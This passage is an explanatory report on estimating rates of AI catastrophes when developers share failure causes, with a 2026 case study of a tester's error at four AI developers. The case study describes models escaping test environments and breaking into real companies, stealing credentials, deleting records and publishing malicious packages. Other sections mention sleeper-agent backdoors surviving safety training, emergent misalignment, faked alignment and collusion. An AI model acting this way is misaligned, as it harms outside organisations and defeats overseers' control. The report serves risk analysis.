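# Estimating the rate of AI catastrophes when developers share causes of failure

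## What is being estimated, and why shared causes matter

An AI catastrophe is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm above some stated threshold, such as a number of deaths or a sum of money. Estimating the rate of AI catastrophes means putting a figure on how often to expect them and describing how uncertain that figure is. Governments, insurers and AI companies want these figures, as they do for floods or reactor accidents, so they can decide how much protection to buy and who should pay for it.

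Flood modellers can check their figures against flood records, but AI has no comparable record, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out in its account of a workshop with 22 experts. The catastrophes being modelled have not occurred, and waiting for one before testing the models would defeat their purpose.

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems (frontier models), and they depend on many of the same suppliers, methods and outside testers, so one fault can affect several of them. The usual statistical shortcuts treat each company as an independent trial, like a coin toss. When companies share causes of failure, those shortcuts can be wrong by a factor of millions.

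### The threshold of harm

Estimating the rate of AI catastrophes requires a definition of catastrophe. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, provides a legal one. *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models)* (2025), the law's entry in the online archive AGORA, sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from a single incident to which a developer's frontier model materially contributes. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

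Other definitions set much higher thresholds. The research group MIT FutureTech gave experts a five-level scale on which "catastrophic" starts above one million deaths or at $100 billion in losses. On that scale, an incident that killed 60 people would rank as "substantial", two levels below the top, and one that caused $2 billion of property damage as "severe". Either could exceed California's threshold.

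The number of incidents falls quickly as the severity threshold rises. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* describes a tracker covering 1,600 reported incidents of every severity. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed a June 2026 export of that tracker containing 1,498 incidents. For direct financial harm, 1,166 were rated 1 and only ten were rated 5, the highest level. Those ten ratings are not evidence of ten losses above $100 billion, because a language model assigned them from submitted reports, and the export's 0-to-5 scale need not match the bands that MIT FutureTech gave its experts. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows the same pattern for autonomous-vehicle incidents from 2014 to 2025, of which 96% were negligible or minor and three were substantial. One of those three concerned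 the navigation app Waze during a wildfire, not an autonomous vehicle in the usual sense.

An analyst must also decide what counts as AI, as that last case shows. The MIT tracker includes many kinds of algorithmic and automated systems. One entry is a 2018 incident that harmed airline passengers and crew, rated 4 for direct physical harm. SB 53 would exclude it whatever the death toll, because the act covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and no such model existed in 2018. The count also depends on how autonomous the AI must be. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public log of cyberattacks that involved AI, listed 289 reported attacks by 17 November 2026. Of these, 146 had confirmed AI use, and in 25 the AI ran the attack on its own. An analyst could defend any of the three numbers as the count of AI cyberattacks.

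Even with fixed definitions, people disagree about individual cases. Two expert reviewers independently rated the severity of ten incidents for MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). Their agreement scored 0.31, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The underlying reports are also a biased sample, since reporting is voluntary. The tracker rates only single incidents, so it leaves out harms that build up slowly across many events, such as job losses.

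These disagreements matter less at the highest thresholds, because nobody has yet recorded a qualifying event. On 9 October 2026, Anadolu Agency's *AI firms prepare for backlash over potential catastrophic event* cited an Axios report that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were preparing for the political aftermath of a future catastrophe. They had in mind a cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access, electricity or water, and insiders thought it could happen within six to 12 months.

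### Rates, exposure and uncertainty

A rate is the expected number of events per unit of exposure, where exposure measures how much opportunity for events there has been. The unit here is the developer-year, which is one developer operating for one year. Five developers over ten years make 50 developer-years, and at a rate of 0.01 catastrophes per developer-year they would have 0.5 catastrophes on average. The unit is crude, since a company with a billion users adds no more to the total than a company with a few thousand. The choice of unit can also change the direction of a trend. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of how insurers might cover AI agents, finds that incidents per unit of usage appear to be falling, while the largest losses from single incidents appear to be growing.

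A Poisson process is the simplest model of events that arrive at random. It assumes that every stretch of exposure carries the same chance of an event, whatever happened before, and that events come one at a time. With rate λ and exposure T, the probability of exactly k events is

e^(−λT) × (λT)^k / k!

For example, at a rate of 0.01 per year, one developer has a probability of e^(−0.1), or about 90%, of going ten years without a catastrophe. At rates this small, the yearly rate and the yearly probability of a catastrophe are almost equal (a rate of 0.01 gives a probability of 0.995%), so "1% a year" can describe either.

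Neither assumption fits AI well. The log of AI-assisted cyberattacks contains five incidents for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to mid-November. Some of that growth may reflect closer attention from the press and security firms, but a constant rate is implausible. Analysts usually address this by giving each year its own rate and replacing λT with the sum of the yearly values. The other assumption, that events come one at a time, is false when one fault affects four developers in the same week. Analysts can still use the model if they count occasions instead of failures, which makes the four failures one event.

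The upper 95% confidence bound is the rate at which a count as low as the observed one or lower would occur only one time in 20. One event in 50 developer-years gives a best estimate of 0.02 per developer-year and an upper bound of about 0.095, nearly five times the estimate. A count of zero also gives an upper bound. The 95% is how often the method gives a bound above the true rate over many uses, not the probability that the true rate lies below this particular bound.

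Calculating that probability requires a prior, the probability distribution that an analyst assigns to the unknown rate before using the data. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior, the updated distribution. Suppose an analyst initially assigns a 50% probability to a rate of 0.01 per developer-year and 50% to a rate of 0.1. One event in 50 developer-years is about nine times as likely under the lower rate, so the posterior puts 90% on 0.01 and 10% on 0.1. Every other rate has zero probability in the prior, so it also has zero probability in the posterior, however much data the analyst collects.

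Both calculations treat the 50 developer-years as 50 separate trials. But for a fault that would strike all five developers at once, ten calendar years count as only ten trials.

### Three rates and an example

"The rate of AI catastrophes" can mean at least three things. The per-developer rate is the expected number of catastrophes per year at a given developer, from all causes. The industry-wide rate is the expected number of occasions per year on which at least one developer has a catastrophe. The joint rate is the expected number of occasions per year on which several developers fail from the same cause.

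If five developers each have a 1% chance of catastrophe in a given year, and their risks are independent, the chance that all five avoid catastrophe is 0.99^5, or 95.1%. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore about 4.9%, and the chance that all five fail in the same year is 0.01^5, or one in ten billion. If every catastrophe instead comes from a fault common to all five, they always fail together, so the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to 1% and the chance of all five failing rises to 1%. The table also includes an intermediate case, where a shared fault accounts for a tenth of each developer's risk.

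| Source of each developer's 1% | At least one developer fails | All five fail | Expected number of developers failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate causes only | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion | 0.05 |
| One-tenth from a fault common to all five | 4.5% | 0.1% | 0.05 |
| Common faults only | 1% | 1% | 0.05 |

The last column stays the same because sharing causes doesn't change the expected number of failures when each developer's risk is held at 1%. It makes failures more likely to happen together, which can reduce the chance of at least one catastrophe while making several at once far more likely.

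The middle row matters most in practice. A small common fault lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe only slightly, from 4.9% to 4.5%, but it multiplies the chance of all five by about ten million. An analyst who ignores a modest amount of sharing will therefore estimate the industry-wide rate roughly correctly but put the joint rate far too low. In the top row the joint rate is zero, because all five catastrophes could happen together only if five separate causes coincided, which has a one-in-ten-billion chance.

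Even an exact per-developer rate does not determine the chance of at least one catastrophe or the chance that every developer fails. If each of five developers has a 1% annual chance of failure, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year could be anywhere from 1%, if they always fail together, to 5%, if no two ever fail in the same year. The chance of all five failing could be anywhere from zero to 1%. Only information about how the failures depend on each other can narrow these ranges, and the number of pairs to consider grows quickly, from ten with five developers to 45 with ten. Jackson and colleagues count pairs in the same way for the quantities inside a single risk model, and observe that most current models assume independence with little justification.

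The comparison also holds each developer's risk at 1%, but real shared components can change that risk. If all five companies adopt a new tool that adds a 0.1% yearly chance of common failure to their existing separate risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe rises slightly, from 4.9% to 5.0%. If the tool is safer than what each company would have built alone, every developer's own risk may fall even as the joint rate rises.

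### Who needs which rate

Jackson and colleagues argue that different governance questions may need different models, and that using one model for all of them risks systematic distortion. The same applies to estimating the three rates.

A developer needs to know its own rate to decide whether to release a model, and a regulator needs the same rate to decide whether that developer has done enough. SB 53 also addresses risk one developer at a time. Under the act's text in AGORA, each large frontier developer publishes its own safety framework, assesses catastrophic risk from its own models, and regularly sends California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using those models internally. If five developers each honestly assessed their risk at 1%, the state still wouldn't know whether the chance of at least one catastrophe was 1% or 5%.

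A government has to protect the public no matter which company fails, so it needs the industry-wide rate. California's latest proposals also cover the whole industry. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom recommended on 18 November 2026 that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, widen incident reporting and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. But a government that tracked only the industry-wide rate would judge the industry with common faults nearly five times safer than the independent one, even though both produce the same number of failures. It also needs the joint rate if five simultaneous failures would do more than five times the damage of one.

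The joint rate determines how much capital an insurer must hold. Suppose one insurer covers all five developers for $1 billion each. Its expected payout is $50 million a year whether or not their failures are linked. To be able to pay in 199 years out of 200, it needs $1 billion if the developers fail independently, because two or more of them fail in the same year only about once in a thousand years. If they fail only together, it needs $5 billion, because that happens once in a hundred years. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* makes the general point that more variable losses require much larger capital buffers, even when the expected loss is the same. It adds that diversification can fail altogether when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that rare, enormous losses dominate the total. Exposure to catastrophe then grows faster than premiums as the insurer adds policies.

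Planners of emergency capacity face the same problem with repair crews, hospital beds and backup power instead of capital. If AI-driven attacks cut off one city's water this year and shut down another city's banks the next, the same specialists can deal with both, but not if a common fault causes both in the same week. The incident reports that SB 53 requires may not help planners much in telling these situations apart. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised, aggregated information on critical safety incidents each year. This would show how many incidents occurred, but not which ones shared a cause, unless the office chose to add that.

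## What AI developers share

A coupling factor is a feature that lets one cause of failure reach several AI developers, such as a shared part, piece of code, procedure or supplier. Estimating the joint rate starts with listing these factors. A chip fault and a gap in a training method differ in how often they arise, how many developers they reach and whether they cause any harm.

*The AI Resilience Challenge*, a 2026 report by the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen, divides these links into concentration and correlation. According to Teleborsa's *Sistemi di AI diversi, vulnerabilità comuni*, concentration means that organisations depend on the same supplier, model or infrastructure, so a single disruption hits all of them. Correlation means that systems from different suppliers fail in similar ways because they have similar data, designs or decision logic. Concentration is visible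 in contracts, but correlation is harder to spot and may only emerge as a pattern across insurance claims, complaints and lawsuits. Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken* adds that companies that spread their business over several AI providers can get a false sense of security.

The report is based on 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives, so it supports the distinction but doesn't measure how often different systems fail alike. The section "Testing models for rare failures" covers those measurements. The report is about companies that use AI, but the distinction works just as well for companies that build it.

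### Chips and their makers

Training and running a large AI model takes thousands of accelerators, chips that do many calculations in parallel. Nvidia has about 70% of the market, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). The leading developers depend on Nvidia to different degrees. The capacity figures below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Most of the chip details come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

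| Developer | Capacity at end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Mostly Nvidia |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | About three-quarters of Google's whole fleet is its own TPUs, the rest Nvidia |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | About half Amazon's Trainium, the rest Google TPUs and Nvidia |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | About 80% of Meta's whole fleet is Nvidia, 20% AMD |
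| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Nvidia, at least in the capacity it rents to Anthropic |

These are rough estimates. Anthropic's Trainium share, for example, could be anywhere from 35% to 70%. But every row includes some Nvidia chips, so a flaw in Nvidia's designs could affect all five developers. This could happen in at least three ways, and each needs its own estimate.

A silent computing error is a wrong result that a chip returns without warning. Many such errors come from a defect in a single chip, which makes them idiosyncratic, but a design error affects every copy of the chip. In 1994 a mathematician noticed that Intel's Pentium processor got certain divisions slightly wrong, and every early Pentium turned out to have the same flaw. An AI developer would probably notice a large error, since it would spoil a training run or make the model visibly worse. To cause a catastrophe, an error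 would have to be small enough to pass testing but still damage something critical, for instance by weakening the filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. A count of all silent errors would therefore greatly overstate the danger from shared ones.

A security hole causes no harm until somebody uses it, so its contribution to the catastrophe rate depends on how many attackers know about it, what they want and how quickly developers install the fix. An attacker could use the hole to steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or to switch off its safeguards. The attacker could target all five developers within a week or save the hole for one of them, so the developers won't necessarily all fail even if they all have the hole.

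An interruption of supply is the easiest of the three to imagine. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) had a record 72.5% of the market for making other companies' chips in the second quarter of 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). Its share of the most advanced processors is about 90% (The News International, *Global semiconductor market set to pass $1tn in 2026*). The same article describes high-bandwidth memory as a second bottleneck. According to a study by Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics, 88% of Taiwan's chip plants are in zones of extreme earthquake risk (cited in El Español, *La IA o los desastres naturales multiplican los riesgos económicos*, 2026).

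A major earthquake could stop chip deliveries to every developer at once, but the chips already in data centres would keep working. No AI system would harm anyone, so the event would not count as an AI catastrophe under any of the definitions in the previous section. Earthquakes have a long record, which makes this probability easier to estimate than the other two, but including it in a catastrophe rate would mostly count product delays as catastrophes. A chip shortage would affect the rate indirectly if it led every developer to cut back on safety testing, because their risks would then all rise together.

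### What a mix of chips protects against

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium protect against faults that are confined to one family of chips. Semafor's *The tiny chips behind Amazon's big AI investment* reports that Amazon's chip designers lent Anthropic a first-generation Trainium for a weekend. In that time, an Anthropic employee found a flaw in its compiler, the software that turns AI algorithms into instructions for the chip. A flaw like that doesn't affect TPUs or Nvidia chips. A developer with several kinds of chip can also run the same calculation on two of them and compare the results, which would expose many silent errors.

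Anthropic has gone furthest in this direction. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the October 2026 filing lists Trainium, TPU, Nvidia and AMD chips, although the first AMD capacity won't arrive until 2027.

Using different brands of chip gives AI developers little protection against an earthquake in Taiwan. Taiwan's TSMC makes chips for Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which are investing in their own designs, according to Tom's Hardware. Broadcom and Marvell together have roughly 95% of the market for helping companies design custom AI chips.

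Using several chip families protects a developer against faults that do harm only if every family fails, but it can increase the risk from security holes, since a hole in any one family may be enough. Suppose each of four families independently has a 1% chance per year of an outage. A developer that can move its work between them loses all its computing capacity only if all four are out at once, a one in 100 million chance. Now suppose each family instead has a 1% chance per year of a hole through which an attacker could steal the model. A developer that keeps a copy of its model on each has a 3.9% chance of being exposed.

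### Software, encryption and cloud providers

Every accelerator needs firmware, the built-in code that controls it, and drivers, which let the rest of the computer use it. Developers who use Nvidia chips also rely on CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming them, which Semafor credits with much of the company's lead over its competitors. Nvidia's share of accelerators is therefore a rough guide to how widely a bug in its software would spread.

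Updates are another coupling factor. Teleborsa notes that AI is speeding up the discovery of software flaws, which pushes organisations to update the same systems at the same time. Updating quickly gives attackers less time to exploit a flaw, but it also spreads a bad update faster. The resulting failures mostly stop work, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in a day.

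Developers also use open-source code to train models and run them for users. One widely used example is PyTorch, a library for building neural networks. Developers publish little about which versions they run and how much they have rewritten, so outsiders can't say how many of them a bug in the public code would affect.

AI developers rely on the same few encryption methods to protect their weights and to check that updates are genuine. OpenSSL, an open-source encryption library that much of the internet used for secure connections, contained a bug known as Heartbleed for about two years before its disclosure in 2014. Anyone who knew of the bug could read fragments of a server's memory, including passwords and secret keys. A bug in one library affects only its users, who can often install a fix within days, whereas a weakness in a method's mathematics would affect every library that uses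 the method. Replacing a method can take years.

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest American data-centre owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the capacity they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Microsoft and CoreWeave supply both companies, and SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic and Google while developing competing models.

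These ties will last for years. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reported that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that relying on a few partners could harm its access to computing power. Data centres owned by different companies may also be near each other, since Texas and Virginia hold over 40% of current and planned US data-centre capacity, according to Swiss Re (2026).

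A break-in to the systems a cloud provider uses to manage its customers' machines would be more dangerous than an outage caused by a storm in Virginia, because the intruder might then reach the models of several developers. The concentration figures show how many developers such a break-in could affect, but not how likely it is.

### Training data, architecture and training methods

The first source of correlation, in the Zurich report's sense, is training data. Developers first train their models on enormous collections of text (pretraining), much of it from the same public websites. Anyone who planted harmful material on those sites could affect several models without breaking into any company.

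Training on ordinary text may also give different developers' models the same weakness. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) discusses an experiment in which Betley and colleagues briefly trained language models on a single further task, writing insecure code. The models then behaved badly on a wide range of other subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Later work by Wang and colleagues traced the effect to "evil" characters that the models had learned to represent during pretraining. If these characters come from text that every developer uses, every developer's models may have the same weakness. Extending the result to all developers is an inference, since the original experiment mainly used OpenAI's models.

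The leading language models also have nearly the same architecture, the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. It is a type of neural network that works out how strongly each piece of a text bears on the others. Suppose transformers had a flaw that made safety instructions lose their influence after an AI agent had worked continuously for several days. Every developer's models would have the flaw from the start, but nobody would see it while agents worked for only an hour. One company might start running week-long agents this spring and another two years later, so the same flaw would cause failures two years apart. A certain model size, an unusual input or a new kind of tool could also trigger a shared flaw.

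Hubinger and colleagues (2024) showed that a defect can stay hidden through safety training, although they had to plant the defect themselves. They built a model with a backdoor that made it misbehave only when its prompt contained a particular trigger. Several standard alignment techniques together failed to remove the backdoor.

It is easy to underestimate the risk of developers failing in different years. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all five developers have a dormant flaw, and that if they do, each has a 10% chance per year of triggering it for the first time. Each developer then has a 1% chance of failure in the first year, as in the previous section's example, and the chance that all five fail in that year is only one in a million. Over ten years, if nobody fixes the flaw, the chance that all five fail is 1.2%. If the five developers had independent 1% yearly risks instead, that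 ten-year chance would be about one in 125,000. An analyst who counted only failures in the same year would miss almost all of the risk from the shared flaw. Analysts therefore have to decide beforehand whether failures years apart count towards the joint rate if they have the same cause.

The one advantage of delay is that other developers can take warning from the first failure. How much that helps depends on whether the developer that failed first finds the real cause and tells its competitors, and on whether they can fix it without replacing the architecture.

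After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and those predictions become the score. Dung and Mai call RLHF a default part of many developers' training. RLHF depends on people being able to recognise a good answer. If they tend to reward confident mistakes, models at several companies will learn to make them, even if the companies share no supplier.

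AI developers often use the same outside contractors to recruit people who judge answers, write training examples and test finished models. One contractor's faulty instructions can therefore affect several developers' work. In the best-documented case, which the next section describes, an evaluation company's error affected four developers in 2026.

### Safety techniques with the same weaknesses

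No known safety technique is fully reliable, so developers combine several and hope that one will work where another fails. Engineers call this defence in depth. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both described it as part of their approach to safety.

Dung and Mai show that the chance of all the techniques failing together depends heavily on whether they fail independently. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, the chance is 10%, and nine of the techniques add no protection. As with the five developers in the previous section, a small overlap accounts for most of the risk. If 1% of situations defeat all ten techniques, they fail together at least 1% of the time.

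Dung and Mai checked seven techniques against seven failure modes to see which techniques share weaknesses. A failure mode is a condition under which a technique has a real chance of failing. Examples are a sudden jump in AI capabilities, models that pretend to be aligned during training, AI systems that collude with each other, and dangerous generalisation (a model learns the wrong lesson from its safety training and acts on it in new situations).

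Three of the seven techniques share almost all their failure modes. RLHF has five of the seven. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which replaces the human judges with an AI, has the same five plus collusion, as does weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the standard training process all three fit into and to the assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing one. None of the three has the remaining failure mode, which is being too expensive for developers to use.

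Other pairs of techniques share fewer failure modes. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Debate can expose a model that is only pretending to be aligned, which representation engineering may miss. Representation engineering, unlike debate, is not vulnerable to collusion. In the authors' table, dangerous generalisation is the only failure mode that clearly affects both, and it affects six of the seven techniques.

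The analysis is presented as exploratory, and it has gaps that matter for estimating rates. By design, it covers general failure modes that could affect many techniques, which makes overlap more likely to appear. It also leaves out monitoring and safety testing, which might catch failures that the training techniques miss. Some entries in its table are debatable. For example, the table lists iterated amplification, in which a person splits a hard task into easier ones for AI systems, as not prone to deception or collusion, but according to the text it may be prone to both. A mark in the table shows only that a technique could fail under some condition, not how often that condition arises, so the table can suggest which failures to treat as linked but can't supply their probabilities.

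This kind of overlap raises two of the three rates. If one developer's safeguards all have the same weakness, that developer's own rate is higher than one would expect from the number of safeguards. The joint rate also rises when several developers rely on the same safeguards.

### Four forms of dependence

Coupling factors can make developers' failures depend on each other in four ways, and the same factor can work in more than one of them. One is a simultaneous shock, in which a single event affects several developers at about the same time, so the others have no time to learn from the first failure. This could happen if an intruder took over a cloud provider's management systems.

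A dormant shared defect, such as the hypothetical transformer flaw, is present at every developer but causes failures at different times. The first failure raises the estimated risk at the other developers, because it shows that the defect exists and can do harm.

Shared conditions, such as competitive pressure, raise or lower every developer's risk even when developers have no fault in common. If every company shortens its safety testing to keep up, one might miss a security hole and another a deceptive model. These failures would have different immediate causes, so incident reports could easily list them as unrelated. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing to mean that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to automate AI research. Competitive pressure does not rule out every slowdown,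 since the same filing disclosed a month-long pause in AI training, according to Hindustan Times.

Competitive pressure can also create shared defects. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation cost developers the least, and they also overlap most in how they fail. Companies that independently choose the cheapest safeguards will therefore end up with the same weaknesses.

In contagion, a failure at one developer causes a failure at another. Thieves might use one company's stolen model to break into its competitors, or an intruder in SpaceX's own systems might move into the computing capacity that SpaceX rents to Anthropic and Google. Similarly, Swiss Re Institute and the London School of Economics say in a study described by El Español that the damage from an economic crisis may depend less on the size of the first shock than on where it starts, which dependencies it activates and how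 fast it spreads.

The form of dependence between developers determines what an analyst should conclude from a failure. Suppose one of five developers has a catastrophe in March and another has one in June. If the cause was contagion, preventing the first catastrophe would probably have prevented the second, and the developers now at risk are those with links to the first two. If the cause was a shared dormant defect, preventing the first would not have prevented the second, and the other three developers are in danger whether or not they have any links. If the cause was competitive pressure, fixing the faults behind both catastrophes would barely reduce anyone's risk. An analyst can't distinguish these explanations, or rule out coincidence, from the dates alone.

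## One testing error at four developers in 2026

Between 30 July and 18 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during security tests. All four had used the same outside tester, an Israeli start-up called Irregular, whose test machines had internet access by mistake.

None of the break-ins was a catastrophe. Nobody reported a death, an injury or a loss anywhere near California's $1 billion threshold. But counting the break-ins involves many of the same difficulties as counting catastrophes with a shared cause, and the companies have published enough detail to work through those difficulties.

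### What happened

Before releasing a model, developers hire firms like Irregular to find out how much it could help a hacker. In the usual exercise, known as capture the flag, the tester gives the model a fictional scenario and asks it to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Developers switch off the safeguards that normally block hacking, because they want to measure what the model can do. The exercise is therefore safe only if the simulated network is sealed off from the real world.

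According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a statement by OpenAI (2026), the models' instructions wrongly stated that they had no internet access. In one scenario, Irregular also invented a company whose name matched a real web domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its staff usually check for such overlaps but missed this one because the site was little known. Some models searched for the fictional company and attacked the real one.

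*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) reports Meta's case, and Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* describes Google's. The table combines these accounts with a later assessment in which Anthropic added a fourth incident to its original three.

| Developer | Date (2026) | Model | Reported harm | Did the model stop? |
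|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered outside systems | No, it broke in after failing to abort its task |
| Anthropic | April to July | Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took credentials and user data from one company and deleted records | No |
| Anthropic | April to July | Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | No |
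| Anthropic | April to July | Internal research model | Entered one company's systems | Yes |
| OpenAI | Not stated | Not named | Exploited a real website and used credentials it found to operate the site | Not stated |
| Meta | Not stated | Muse Spark | Entered one company's systems and changed them | Not stated |
| Google | May | A Gemini model, not the latest | Entered three companies' systems | Yes, all three times |

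The table contains nine incidents, counting Google's as three. The number of organisations affected is less clear. Irregular says that different models attacked the same domain, so several of the incidents may have had the same victim.

### From runs to a rate

Anthropic began reviewing its past tests on 23 July and found three incidents the next day, in six runs out of 141,006. It is tempting to read this as a rate of one break-in per 23,500 runs. But Anthropic describes the 141,006 as runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, and it hasn't published how many ran on machines with Irregular's error. The chance of a break-in in any one run has two parts:

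P(break-in) = P(internet open by mistake) × P(break-in, if the internet is open by mistake)

Six divided by 141,006 is an estimate of the left-hand side. The last term, the rate per exposed run, could be much higher. It would be 0.06% if the error affected 10,000 of the runs and 0.6% if it affected only 1,000.

The two parts can change separately. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular has cut off all internet access for the models it tests, which should bring the first part close to zero at Irregular. The second part stays the same and would matter again if another tester made the same mistake.

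Anthropic's count also rose in August. While gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, Anthropic found runs with internet access that its first search had missed. One of them contained the January break-in, bringing the total to four incidents in seven runs. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

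Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the original figure, even though the number of known break-ins had risen. The apparent rate fell because the wider search included training runs and many tests that had nothing to do with hacking.

The runs also can't be treated as equal, independent trials. Four of the seven used the same model in the same scenario and hit the same target, so they are closer to one observation than to four. The seven runs each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and Irregular says the break-ins usually came late, often after hundreds of turns. A run that ended within an hour had little chance to go wrong, but it adds as much to the denominator as one that lasted all day.

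Irregular puts the rate of break-ins at fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Anthropic's rate of 1 in 23,500 is compatible with that but doesn't confirm it, because Irregular's figure covers its own simulations and Anthropic's covers a broader set of tests for one developer. The disclosures imply at least 12 runs with break-ins: seven at Anthropic, three at Google and at least one each at OpenAI and Meta. If Irregular's figure includes them all, the company must have run more than 120,000 advanced simulations. It doesn't say how many of those had internet access by mistake, so the rate per exposed run can't be calculated here either.

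A separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does provide a rate per exposed run. In July, AISI ran hacking challenges 122 times and deliberately gave the models internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. That rate of 8.2% is about 1,900 times the figure from Anthropic's first review.

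The 8.2% can't fill the gap in Irregular's data, because AISI counted failed attempts as well as successful ones. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. The rate also varied widely between models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). Five other models took none in a combined 44 runs.

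Some of AISI's runs also influenced later ones, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, which is a small example of contagion between developers.

### One scenario or several

Irregular and Anthropic give conflicting accounts of the error. Irregular says the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, and that every later disclosure refers to the issue one of its customers first disclosed on 30 July, the date of Anthropic's report. In a Bloomberg story that NDTV Profit carried as *Google Joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta In Disclosing AI Hacks*, Irregular confirmed that the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue. But Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and the details support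 this. For example, the overlapping company name explains the Opus 4.7 incident but has no role in Anthropic's account of the Mythos 5 incident.

Both accounts could be partly right. In its post, Irregular focuses on the scenario with the overlapping name and attributes most of the problems it found to controls on internet access. One faulty setting could have given several scenarios internet access, with the name causing a problem in only one of them. For Anthropic's own incidents, Anthropic's account seems more reliable because it is more specific, although neither company has published the configuration needed to confirm it.

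It is also unclear whether Irregular made one mistake or several similar ones. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said that the AI labs and Irregular weren't fully aligned on testing procedures and safeguards. If Irregular got one setting wrong, correcting it would have protected all four developers. If each developer had its own misunderstanding with Irregular, the coupling factor was how Irregular agreed tests with its customers. In that case, correcting one developer's set-up would have left the other three exposed.

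An analyst could count one shared issue, at least three scenarios, four developers, nine incidents or at least 12 runs, depending on the unit. The joint rate counts occasions, so the right count is one. Treating the nine incidents as independent would greatly exaggerate how much evidence they provide.

Anthropic's first break-in happened in January and Google's three in May, which suggests a dormant shared defect rather than a simultaneous shock. In principle, the other developers could have had months of warning from the January break-in, but nobody noticed it until August.

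### Why the discoveries came together

All nine incidents had happened by 29 July, but none was public yet. The discoveries began with an unrelated break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models got into Hugging Face's systems during internal tests in July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

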